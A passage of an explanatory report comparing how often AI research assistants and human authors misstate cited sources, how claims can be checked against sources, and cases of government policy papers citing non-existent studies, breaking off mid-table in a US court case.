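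Treating a passing mention as a finding can make limited evidence look strong. If five reports each mention a sugar tax once in their introductions, an assistant might count them as five studies of sugar taxes. Asking for quotations would not prevent this, because a quotation may be accurate even if the source says nothing else about the topic. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code matched their articles word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

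Each tool then wrote a synthesis of the literature, and two experts scored the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. They found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. One expert, who had not worked on the original review, scored accuracy at 3.6–3.8 out of 5 and insight at 2.3–2.5. The other, who had led that review, gave higher scores, especially to Claude Code. The low insight scores may be partly due to the instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not call for interpretation.

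Both experts objected to how confidently the tools described agreement in the literature. The instructions had forbidden the word "consensus" unless the articles demonstrated one, yet NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus". A minister who reads that experts agree is unlikely to ask for more evidence, so an author should check such a statement even if every cited study is real.

The experts also found an error that checking claims against their cited sources would miss. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had represented the articles correctly, and only someone who knew the earlier work would have noticed that the articles were wrong.

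### Models reading policy documents

Academic articles usually state their main finding, whereas policy documents often leave a policy's purpose implicit. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could fill in the STIP Compass, a European Commission and OECD survey in which national officials describe their countries' science, technology and innovation policies.

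The researchers used text supplied by the OECD from web pages that officials had cited for 845 policy initiatives in Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Spain and Türkiye. GPT-4o used this text to choose standard codes for each initiative's policy instruments, target groups and themes, and to write short descriptions of the initiative and its objectives. The researchers then compared its responses with the officials' responses.

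The paper's abstract reports "high agreement" of 84–95% on the codes, but this counts the model and the official as agreeing on an initiative if they had at least one code in common. By that measure, they agreed on policy instruments for 85% of initiatives, target groups for 95% and themes for 84%.

Sharing one code is a weak test of agreement. Officials chose about 4.5 target groups per initiative and the model chose about 5.6, from the 33 in use. If one picked five of the 33 at random and the other picked six, they would share at least one about two-thirds of the time. The model also assigned 82% more instrument codes than officials did, which gave it more chances to match. Some of the extra codes may be right, but others may repeat the mistake of treating a passing mention as substantial. Someone who read only the abstract could easily misreport the study as finding that the model agreed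 with officials on about nine codes out of ten.

The written answers matched less well. GPT-4o, which also judged the overlap, rated it high or full for 75% of the descriptions but only 42% of the objectives. In 36% of cases, the model's and the officials' accounts of an initiative's objectives had nothing in common. Cole and colleagues found that the model tended to describe procedures where officials described broader aims. Not all of these differences are errors, since officials may know about aims that the web pages do not mention. But an author who used the model's summaries to compare countries might learn how a scheme distributes grants without learning what the government hoped to achieve.

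The researchers excluded many initiatives from the comparison because they had little or no web text, or because the researchers could not identify a policy instrument in it. The share that remained ranged from 41% in Türkiye to 68% in Germany. A model newer than GPT-4o might describe objectives better, but a comparison based only on these web pages would still miss many policies, and more of them in some countries than in others.

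## How often human authors make the same errors

Human authors also misstate their sources. In medical journals, where researchers have studied the problem for 40 years, about one citation in six is wrong in some way and about one in twelve is seriously wrong. The two available samples of policy documents had higher error rates. AI research assistants have generally done worse than journal authors, but the evidence does not show whether they do worse than the people who write policy papers.

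### What researchers found in medical journals

Researchers call a citation that misstates its source a quotation error, even if the author paraphrased the source. To find these errors, they usually pick references from published articles and compare each source with the claim it is cited for. In a major error, the source contradicts the claim, fails to support it or has nothing to do with it. A minor error leaves the main point intact. In 1985, De Lacey and colleagues gave the example of an article that mentioned 42 patients when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some researchers also count secondary citations, where an author cites a review for a finding that comes from another study.

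*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies covering 7,321 references. In 25 of the studies, researchers chose the references at least partly at random, and in 15, two or more people checked each reference independently. Overall, 25.4% of references had a quotation error, with major errors in 11.9% and minor errors in 11.5%. Error rates in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%, with no trend over time.

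Most of those studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, which exaggerates the error rate because authors often cite one reference for several claims. If an article cites a report for two claims and gets one wrong, the error rate is 100% when counted by reference but 50% when counted by claim.

Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, estimated the error rate per claim from 15 studies in which subject experts had found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24 per 100 references. Most of the studies had not recorded how many claims the references supported, but four that did averaged 1.66 claims per reference. From that average, Mogull estimated that all the references together supported about 5,535 claims, which gives 14.5 errors per 100 claims. About 65% of the errors were major. Mogull also left out secondary citations where the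 data allowed, which lowered the rate slightly.

Tests of AI tools usually count claims, so a human error rate per claim is the better comparison. But Mogull's estimate may be too low, because many of the original researchers recorded a result for only one claim per reference. Multiplying by 1.66 then adds claims to the total without adding any errors in those claims.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covers 32,074 claims published between 1984 and 2022. Baethge and Jergas added 18 newer studies to their earlier review and switched to a rate per claim.

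| Review | Studies | Errors as a share of | All errors | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | References, in most studies | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | Claims, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | Claims, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in how the rate was calculated. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the 28 older studies by the new method, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

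The error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies whose number of claims had to be estimated and 21.5% in the other 24, so the true average may be closer to a fifth than a sixth. Judges agreed well in the seven studies that measured agreement (an average kappa of 0.73, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Journal prestige is a poor predictor of error rates, explaining only 7.5% of the variation.

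Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery*. They read the sources for all 229 references in one 2024 issue of a leading surgical journal and found errors in 20.1% of the references, including major errors in 9.2%. When an error seemed to fit two grades of severity, they chose the more severe one.

### Other fields and policy documents

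Psychologists seem to make serious errors about as often as medical researchers. Cobb and colleagues graded 3,347 claims in 89 psychology articles, and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the research they cited, according to *Telephone Games*, a paper on how citation errors spread. In ecology, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations. According to *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all, and another 11.1% were open to a different reading. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* reports a far higher rate, 44.8%, from a review of more than 1,400 papers.

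Legal briefs are closer to policy research, because experts write them to inform decision-makers. In 2025, Marcus and colleagues examined 16 briefs that the American Psychological Association had sent to the US Supreme Court and other courts. About 7% of the citations misrepresented the research, and another 20% left out important qualifications.

The best evidence on policy documents comes from Hui, Sheridan Rains and colleagues (2019), in *The accuracy and accessibility of cited evidence*. They took the ten most recent mental health policy documents (published between 2013 and 2018) on the UK government's website that cited at least ten scientific articles. From each they chose up to 25 factual statements that cited a single source. One reviewer checked all 236 statements, and a second independently checked a third of them.

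Of these statements, 40.3% misstated their source, with major errors in 19.1% and minor errors in 21.2%. One document said a systematic review of randomised trials had found that exercise relieves depression, but cited a paper about how people keep weight off. Guidance on psychosis cited a handbook of health service costs for a claim about doctors overlooking physical illness. A typical minor error was reporting that 70% of people in drug treatment had mental health problems when the figure in the source was 75%.

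With 236 statements, the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way, and probably wider because the statements came from only ten documents. The reviewers also excluded many documents with few or no references, so the sample represents the better-referenced part of British mental health policy.

*Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)* (Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues) used the same scale as Cobb to grade the 154 citations to peer-reviewed studies in a US government report on children's health. Two people judged each citation, and if they could not agree, they recorded the more lenient grade. They found 48.7% of the citations fully accurate. The first version of the report cited studies that did not exist, so a language model may have helped to write it, and the report cannot serve as a human baseline.

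The studies define their grades differently, but all separate serious errors from lesser ones.

| Documents | Sample | Seriously wrong | Partly wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | 32,074 claims | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Psychology journals | 3,347 claims | 9.5% | About 9% |
| Ecology journals | 306 citations | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| Psychologists' court briefs | 16 briefs | 6.9% | 20.3% |
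| UK mental health policy documents | 236 statements | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| *Make America Healthy Again* report | 154 citations | 20.1% | 31.2% |

The US report drew criticism for its citations, but its share of serious errors was almost the same as that of the ordinary British guidance. Policy writers may make more errors than academics because they often summarise research outside their own field and their documents do not go through journal peer review.

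Both policy samples cover health. Without a baseline for papers on tax, transport or housing, nobody can tell whether AI has made them more or less reliable. A department could establish a baseline by checking the citations in a sample of papers it published before 2022.

### Which errors are typical of people

Human authors seldom cite works that do not exist. Nakken and colleagues obtained all 229 publications on their list. In the much larger audit by Zhao and colleagues, the share of references without a match began to rise only after late 2022. But invented references predate language models. Mogull quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that cited sources could be "occasionally even imaginary".

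The pooled error rates are little help in estimating how often human authors cite invented works, because Jergas and Baethge excluded references too garbled for researchers to trace. People do get bibliographic details badly wrong, but a garbled reference usually began with a real work.

Hui and colleagues could not find or open the sources for 11 (4.7%) of the 236 statements they checked. In their example, a document cited "Sawyer et al. 2007" for a figure on long-term illness but contained no full reference. The writers may have forgotten to include it. A similar gap in an AI-assisted paper should raise more suspicion.

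When the source exists, people and models make many of the same mistakes. In 35 of the 45 major errors that Hui and colleagues found, the source did not support the statement. The most common minor error was to generalise too far, as when a document cited a study of sexual abuse for a claim that also covered emotional and physical trauma.

Human authors make these errors for partly different reasons than language models do. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* suggests that even conscientious authors confuse one source with another, or remember the gist of a paper but not its details. Baethge and Jergas note that authors also move text during revision and leave a citation beside the wrong claim. In such cases the author may know the right source and be able to correct the error quickly. If the author took the claim and the citation from an AI assistant, there may be no right source.

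### How the human and AI rates compare

In the test by Onweller and colleagues, between 23% and 61% of the claims failed the support check, depending on the model, with a median of 46% across the 11 models. The pooled error rate for human authors in medicine is 17%, but the two sets of results also differ in ways other than who wrote the text.

Some differences between the studies make the models look worse than they were. Onweller's software sometimes applied a citation to too many sentences or missed evidence in the source. In the human studies, experts read the sources themselves and could judge which claim the author meant to support. The AI reports were also unchecked drafts, while the journal articles had gone through peer review and editing, which may have removed some errors.

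Other differences make the human authors look worse. The 17% includes secondary citations and minor errors, some of which the AI test would not have counted. The closest human equivalent of an unsupported citation is a major error, which affects about 8% of claims. Experts may also notice subtle errors that a model judge misses.

Nobody has measured how much these differences matter. If half of the failures in the AI test were false alarms, the middle model's failure rate would fall to 23%, which is still above 17% and almost three times the rate of major human errors. The rate for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, would fall to about 12%, which is within the normal range for human authors.

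The study of Google's AI Overviews by Agnoli and colleagues is a closer comparison, because it covered health and the researchers corrected the result to match human judgement. The low end of their estimated failure rate, 31%, is nearly twice the 17% for medical journals. But these were quick answers to difficult questions from the public, and an assistant that spends longer on research might do better.

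Overall, the evidence suggests published journal articles represent their sources more reliably than the unchecked reports that most AI research assistants wrote in 2025 and early 2026. The best models may have closed much of that gap, and later models may do even better.

The evidence does not show that these assistants were worse than human policy writers. Hui and colleagues found a 40% error rate, which is in the middle of the models' range of 23–61%. Counting only the major errors (19%) would favour the human writers, but the AI test also counted some claims as errors because of wrong numbers that Hui's reviewers would have considered minor. A fair test would give the same policy question to officials and to assistants, then have the same experts check both sets of citations without knowing who wrote which.

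### People and models scored by the same measure

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. They ran the tests between early 2024 and March 2025.

They recorded whether each text contained at least one of three kinds of broad conclusion:

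- **A claim about a whole group:** "the drug helps young people with diabetes", when the study reported on particular patients.
- **A switch to the present tense:** "coffee does not increase" a type of irregular heartbeat, when the study found that it "did not".
- **A recommendation:** "doctors should consider this diet", when the study only reported results.

The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

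The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the share. An official who repeated the abstract's wording could greatly overstate the difference.

The gap was larger for the newer models. The odds were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for the experts when the researchers accessed the model directly, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. Instructing models to avoid inaccuracies did not help. In a related test on abstracts, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

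Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed close to the original abstracts, although Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare these models with the experts. In the later test by Singha Roy and colleagues, newer Claude models overstated more conclusions than GPT-5.6 did. An author therefore can't assume that one company's models will always be more cautious.

This measure counts how claims are worded, so it does not show how many are mistaken. A present-tense claim may be justified, and the researchers did not assess whether the evidence supported each one. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office, or an official summarising research in an unfamiliar field, might generalise as much as the models did.

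By contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee report that researchers in an earlier study found summaries of clinical texts by the best-adapted models, including GPT-4, to be more complete and correct than human ones. Both results could be right, since a summary can include every important fact and still state the conclusion too broadly. In a policy paper, stating a conclusion too broadly can matter more than leaving out a fact, because a recommendation often depends on whom a finding applies to.

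### Whether tolerance of human errors should extend to AI

If journals and governments already accept many human errors, one could argue that they should accept a similar number from AI. Some experts think most of the human errors do little harm. In *Citation accuracy, misinformation, and harmless error*, Dvoskin, Krauss and DeMatteo (2025) dispute how Marcus and colleagues graded the psychologists' court briefs. They agree that authors should correct inaccurate citations, but argue that most of those in the briefs probably had little effect on the courts' decisions.

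Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said in a speech that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited findings (quoted in Schneider, 2025, *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*). He said many of these errors are probably not very consequential, though the sloppiness looks bad. The 17% seems to come from Baethge and Jergas, who studied only medicine and counted minor errors, so Thorp's remark slightly overstates their finding.

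Some evidence suggests that many of these errors matter. In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong citations to be highly important to the article's message, 74% to be of intermediate importance, and 5% to be negligible. But an error can matter to an article without changing anyone's decision, and Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is little firm evidence about the consequences.

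Even if language models and human authors make errors at the same rate, volume is one reason to treat AI errors differently. Peoples and colleagues warned in the *BMJ* in 2023 that language models could spread inaccurate citations on an unprecedented scale, although they could also help to reduce them. Suppose an analyst writes one paper a month with 50 cited claims, and 17% of them are wrong, which is eight or nine errors. If an AI assistant lets the analyst write four such papers a month, they will contain about 34 errors, and the officials who read them will have no more time to check.

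Once an existence check has removed fabricated references, the remaining AI errors look much like human ones, and finding them means reading the sources. An author who has read a source can point to the relevant table or explain how a mistake happened, but one who relied on an AI assistant may know no more about the source than the person checking it.

The person who signs a policy paper is accountable for its errors, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. People tolerate honest mistakes partly because they believe the author read the source and misunderstood or misremembered it. Some authors have always cited papers they had not read, which is why Baethge and Jergas's first advice to authors is to read the papers they cite. An AI assistant makes it much easier to compile an entire reference list without reading any of the sources.

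Human error rates therefore do little to justify accepting unchecked AI citations. They are a better reason to check human-written papers too, since two in five of the statements in those British policy documents misstated their source.

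## How to check a claim against its source

After confirming that a cited work exists, a checker looks at whether it supports the claim. Specialists and language models both miss many errors at this stage. People seem to do best when a model shows them the evidence behind its verdict and they make the final decision.

### The steps of the check

This example uses a real source and an invented policy sentence. The source is a short letter from 1980, which reported that addiction to opioids used in hospitals was "rare in medical patients with no history of addiction". *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the letter as an example of a work that authors often misrepresent. A draft paper cites the letter for this sentence: "A 1980 study of patients taking opioids at home showed that they rarely become addicted, so tighter limits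 on prescriptions would do little good."

The checker first splits the sentence into single claims, because a source may support some but not others. This sentence contains four, listed in the table below.

The checker then finds the exact passage for each claim. Searching the document for a figure or key term is a good start, but the checker should also read the surrounding text and, for a table, the headings and notes. If a paragraph cites several sources, the checker has to work out which one the author meant for each claim.

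Next, the checker compares the claim's number, population, date and strength with the passage. The draft matches the letter in describing addiction as rare. If the draft had given a percentage, the checker would also need to see what it was a percentage of. The population is wrong, because the letter covered hospital patients with no history of addiction. The date is right, but the draft uses evidence from 1980 to argue about prescriptions today. The wording is too strong, because "a study showed" suggests more than a short letter.

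Finally, the checker grades each claim.

| Claim in the draft | What the letter contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence dates from 1980 | It appeared in 1980 | Supported |
| It covers patients taking opioids at home | It covers hospital patients | Contradicted |
| The patients rarely became addicted | Addiction was rare among patients with no history of it | Partly supported |
| Tighter limits on prescriptions would do little good | Nothing about limits on prescriptions | Impossible to judge |

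A checker may be unable to judge a claim for two reasons, and should note which one applies. If the checker could not get the text, someone needs to obtain it. If the checker has read the text and it does not address the claim, the citation is unsupported, and the author needs to find another source or present the claim as their own argument.

A corrected sentence might read: "A short letter from 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of it." This sentence is accurate, but it no longer gives much reason to reject tighter limits. Fang and colleagues report that the letter had been cited more than 1,700 times by September 2026, and that in a 2017 analysis fewer than 20% of citations acknowledged that it covered only hospital patients.

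### When a source will not open or another source agrees

In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published the instructions they gave a model for checking citations in deep research reports. The model gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. It can use only the cited source for the first, but any document it retrieves for the second. People can usefully follow the same rules.

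When a paywall or blocked page keeps the checker from reading a source, the right grade for the claim is "impossible to judge" until someone obtains a copy. Treating a failed download as a contradiction would count against accurate claims from subscription journals.

The checker must also grade a citation by the cited source alone, even if another source supports the claim. Suppose a later study found that few patients became addicted to opioids they took at home. The draft's claim might then be true, but the 1980 letter still would not support it. If the checker graded the citation as supported, the wrong reference would stay in the paper, and other authors might copy it. The author should check the later study in the same way and, if it supports the claim, cite it instead.

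According to the instructions, findings from different conditions also need not contradict each other. For example, the addiction rate could be high among patients at home and low among those in hospitals. The letter contradicts the draft's description of who the patients were, but it doesn't show how often patients at home become addicted.

Wu and colleagues give an example of a citation error that a quick check would miss. Gemini's deep research agent, using Gemini 3.7 Flash, described how a machine called a spinning cone column removes alcohol from wine. The agent gave precise temperatures and reported complete recovery of the aroma, but the study it cited was about a different technology, called GoLo, which runs under different conditions. Both technologies remove alcohol from wine, so a reader who checked only the topic would have approved the citation.

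Dates can also need careful checking. One task in the same test allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report cited a study dated only "2024". The publisher's record showed the study had appeared in late September. The same problem could arise in a policy paper that cites a study as evidence of what officials knew when they made a decision.

The models did not always follow the rules. Wu and colleagues audited the results and found that some reports had lost marks because a source was inaccessible. An official who gives an assistant these instructions should still check why it rejected each citation.

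### How well specialists find errors

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists could find errors in AI-written reports on their own subjects. The specialists were doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health, education and environmental engineering. Each wrote six research questions and received reports from three deep research agents: OpenAI's (using o3), Google's (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an open-source agent (using a Qwen model). Each then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each agent, and checked about 40 sentences in each report.

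The researchers had hidden 143 sentences with known answers among these. Twenty-three were sound, and the researchers had introduced an error into each of the other 120. In one, they swapped the findings of two studies. In another, they changed "about one" bacterial cell in 1,000 to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in how well people learned a language to the main one. When the specialists later saw the answers, they agreed with 99.3% of them.

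Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of them contained errors. Most of the specialists' wrong judgments were therefore errors they accepted. They missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, depending on how many of the sound sentences they judged correctly.

They had to decide whether each sentence was true in light of all the published research, and they had to mark a whole sentence unsupported if any detail in it was. In a pilot, some claims took hours to check. People also made more mistakes as a session went on, or when a report was slightly outside their specialism. An official who compares one claim with one document has an easier job, but usually knows less about the subject.

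The researchers then had a model check the same sentences. Where its verdict differed from a specialist's, the specialist read the model's reasons and decided which verdict had better evidence. The specialists did this three times, with a stronger checking system each time, and did not know how good any of the systems was. Their accuracy rose to 80%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

In the first round, the specialists had misjudged 40 sentences that the model got right, and they corrected 32 of them after seeing its advice. They had correctly judged 23 sentences that the model got wrong, and they switched to the wrong answer on only four. Their judgments of another 16 sentences stayed wrong because the model had misjudged those sentences too. Reviewing only disagreements cannot reveal these shared errors.

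Some of the improvement may have come from rereading the sentences, since no comparison group reread them without a model. The test also involved few specialists. It covered 15 reports at three per specialist, which implies five people.

### How well language models judge support

Model judges agree with experts more in some studies than in others. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with experts on computer science reports. When both assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether individual citations supported it. The model was usually more lenient than the experts.

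Two other studies found closer agreement between models and people. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini's labels for five aspects of citations matched the majority view of three people with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a model and an expert judged whether citations in Chinese legal research existed, were faithful to their sources and applied to the question, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa discounts agreement by chance, so the model and the people agreed on at least 79% of items in each study. Sorting citations into defined categories may be easier than deciding whether evidence fully supports a scientific claim.

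Model judges often confuse a source that contradicts a claim with one that does not mention it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed 99 claims that a model had divided equally into supported, refuted and undecided. The expert judged 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 undecided. The totals are fairly close because many of the disagreements cancelled out. A model judge may therefore estimate a report's overall error rate reasonably well and still be wrong about the one claim that matters to an official.

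Model judges also miss errors when they have to assess a whole report at once. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, when giving a single overall rating, agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report favorably, it rarely examined the details. An author should therefore ask the model about one claim at a time and require the exact passage from the source.

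A model may also accept a source because it covers the right topic. Huang and colleagues tested GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with GPT-4.1. It accepted 99% of the supported sentences, but its published scores imply that it caught only about a fifth of the unsupported ones. Their system, DeepFact-Eval, uses follow-up questions to check the details in each document. With GPT-5, it accepted 92% of the supported sentences and caught about 80% of the unsupported ones. The specialists had revised the answers used for scoring partly in response to DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, which may have raised its score.

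### Whether a second model helps

Using a judge model from another developer seems to make little difference by itself. When Hwang and colleagues repeated their test with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the models chose the report that experts preferred in 52–57% of comparisons. The models' scores were also strongly correlated, so two models that approve the same citation may be making the same mistake.

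Some models are better judges than others. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched people's most closely, followed by GPT-5's, while Claude Sonnet 4's were inconsistent. The researchers averaged the Gemini and GPT-5 scores to reduce the influence of either model's bias.

A second model may help more if it reviews the first model's evidence. Huang and colleagues had three checking systems review one another's verdicts, and the review improved accuracy in every pairing. All three systems used OpenAI models, so the improvement did not depend on combining models from different developers.

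There is less evidence about repeating a check in a fresh session. Wu and colleagues had three models score the same reports twice against fixed criteria. GPT-5.5 gave the same score 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88% and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash 81%. Repeating the check may therefore expose some unreliable verdicts, but the model will probably repeat many of its mistakes. The researchers did not test whether repeating a check in a fresh session catches more bad citations.

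### What these rates mean for 100 claims

Suppose a paper has 100 cited claims, 15 of them unsupported. A checker that catches 87% of the unsupported claims and passes 94% of the sound ones would flag about 18 claims, of which 13 would be unsupported and five sound. It would miss the other two unsupported claims.

The 87% and 94% come from Zyskind's separate paper checks, a single study of the narrower task of checking whether a paper answers a particular research question. The table compares them with the rates for two systems in Huang's test.

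| Source of the rates | Claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyskind's paper checks | 18 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT Researcher with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |

GPT Researcher would give the author the least work but leave the most errors in the paper. A short list of flagged claims could mean that the paper is good or that the checker misses errors. An author can find out which by putting errors into a few correct claims and seeing whether the checker flags them.

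The claims a checker accepts are also less reliable when the draft is worse. With the rates from Zyskind's study, if 15 of the 100 claims were unsupported, about one in 40 of the accepted claims would be unsupported. If 46 were unsupported, as in the middle result from Onweller's test of research reports, about one in ten of the accepted claims would be.

### Checking alone or with a model

Huang's test allows a rough comparison of people, a model, and the two together on the same 143 hidden sentences. The time figures cover all the sentences the specialists checked.

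| Who checked | Judged correctly | Specialists' time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 61% | Baseline |
| First model alone | 73% | None |
| Specialists after reviewing the first model's verdicts | 80% | 32% more than baseline |
| Specialists after all three rounds | 91% | 53% more than baseline |

The combined check took longer because the specialists had already checked every sentence on their own. In a policy team, a person could start with the model's findings, which might save time, but they would lose their independent first judgement.

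Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested this approach on court files in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They asked 66 law students to check whether debt collection cases met a list of legal requirements. Some had an assistant that recommended an answer and highlighted the relevant quotations and tables in the files. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those without it. The assistant helped most on requirements that involved a lot of searching, where it reduced errors by up to 62% and time by 34%.

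The right passage may be easier to find in court files than in a policy paper's sources, because court files are more uniform. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students knew exactly which requirements to check. But finding the right passage is also a large part of checking whether a source supports a claim, and a model can find it quickly and leave a person to decide what it means.

Highlighting evidence may help more than summarising it. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe, 206 law students read legal complaints with either AI highlights or AI summaries. The highlights cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while the summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. An author should therefore ask an assistant to find the passage in the original document and then read it there.

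A model working alone can still find many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automated checker that looked for mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent figures. People confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported, but it found only 60% of the mistakes researchers had planted. This suggests that a model can produce a useful list of problems and still miss many others, although the study did not test citations.

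### How often readers open the citations

Few readers will catch an error that the author and checker have missed. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants available in July 2025. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, although ChatGPT had the highest engagement of the nine. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

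In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones unrelated to the answer. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

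In *GhostCite*'s survey of researchers, 77% of those who answered the question said they always verify a reference from an AI tool that looks perfect. They meant checking that the reference exists, for example by searching Google Scholar, and they may overstate how often they do it.

The 12 peer reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed mostly checked citations that were central to a paper's argument and skipped those in the background sections. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which only three to five were truly important. Fang and colleagues also examined the reviewer guidelines of six major computing conferences and found that none explained how to judge whether a citation supports a claim.

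Policy writers may get more readers to look at the evidence by quoting the supporting passage in a note beside each important claim. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence appeared within an answer, for example in a dropdown, than when they had to follow a link.

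## Policy documents published with false or misused citations

Since 2025, several governments and consultancies have published policy documents citing works that do not exist. In most cases, an academic, a journalist or an opposing lawyer found the errors by looking up the references after publication. The governments and consultancies have usually corrected the references and kept their conclusions. South Africa instead withdrew its document. A US court blocked a policy that cited apparently invented studies, though mainly for reasons other than the citations.

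### The US teen pregnancy grants

The US Congress funds local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, and set aside $101 million for 2026. Most of the money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications under new rules, under which programmes would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", defined by the department as understanding how the body works when healthy. That month, HHS cancelled the funding of more than 50 existing programmes, according to Education Week (2026).

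Two counties, a branch of Planned Parenthood and a sex education organisation sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that the notices cited. The plaintiffs' opening brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), reports that two did not exist and that, for another three, the named author had published no such article in the named journal but had published one with a similar title in a different journal. The brief raises no problem with the remaining two.

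The three near matches look like misidentified references, but at least two of the real articles did not support the department's claims, so correcting the journal would not have been enough. HHS cited one on how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the real article analysed infections among adults with several partners. It cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but that article reviewed how well fertility-awareness methods work for family planning.

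HHS has not admitted using AI. The plaintiffs' lawyers inferred from the errors that it had, and the judge later called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The inference is reasonable, since references that a model writes from memory typically combine real authors with altered titles and wrong journals. A careless person could also have garbled the citations to the three real articles, but that would not explain the citations to two articles that do not exist.

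In HHS's *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the department's lawyers argued that the notices explained the new priorities at length, but they did not mention the citations in their arguments on the merits. The plaintiffs pointed out this omission in Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The judge therefore had only one side's account of the references, which is one reason to treat the finding as provisional.

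### What the court decided and why

On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the whole case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) explains why the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably made or explained. The 61-page opinion covers the false citations in one sentence and a quotation from Talmor's statement, and they are relevant to only one of the judge's reasons.

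| Subject | What the judge found at this early stage | Did the finding rely on the false citations? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rules | HHS had not defined terms such as "gender ideology" or the "normalization" of teenage sex, so applicants could not tell what it required | No |
| Abstinence | Uncontested evidence indicated that abstinence-only teaching generally does not work, and HHS had not explained why every programme must use it | No |
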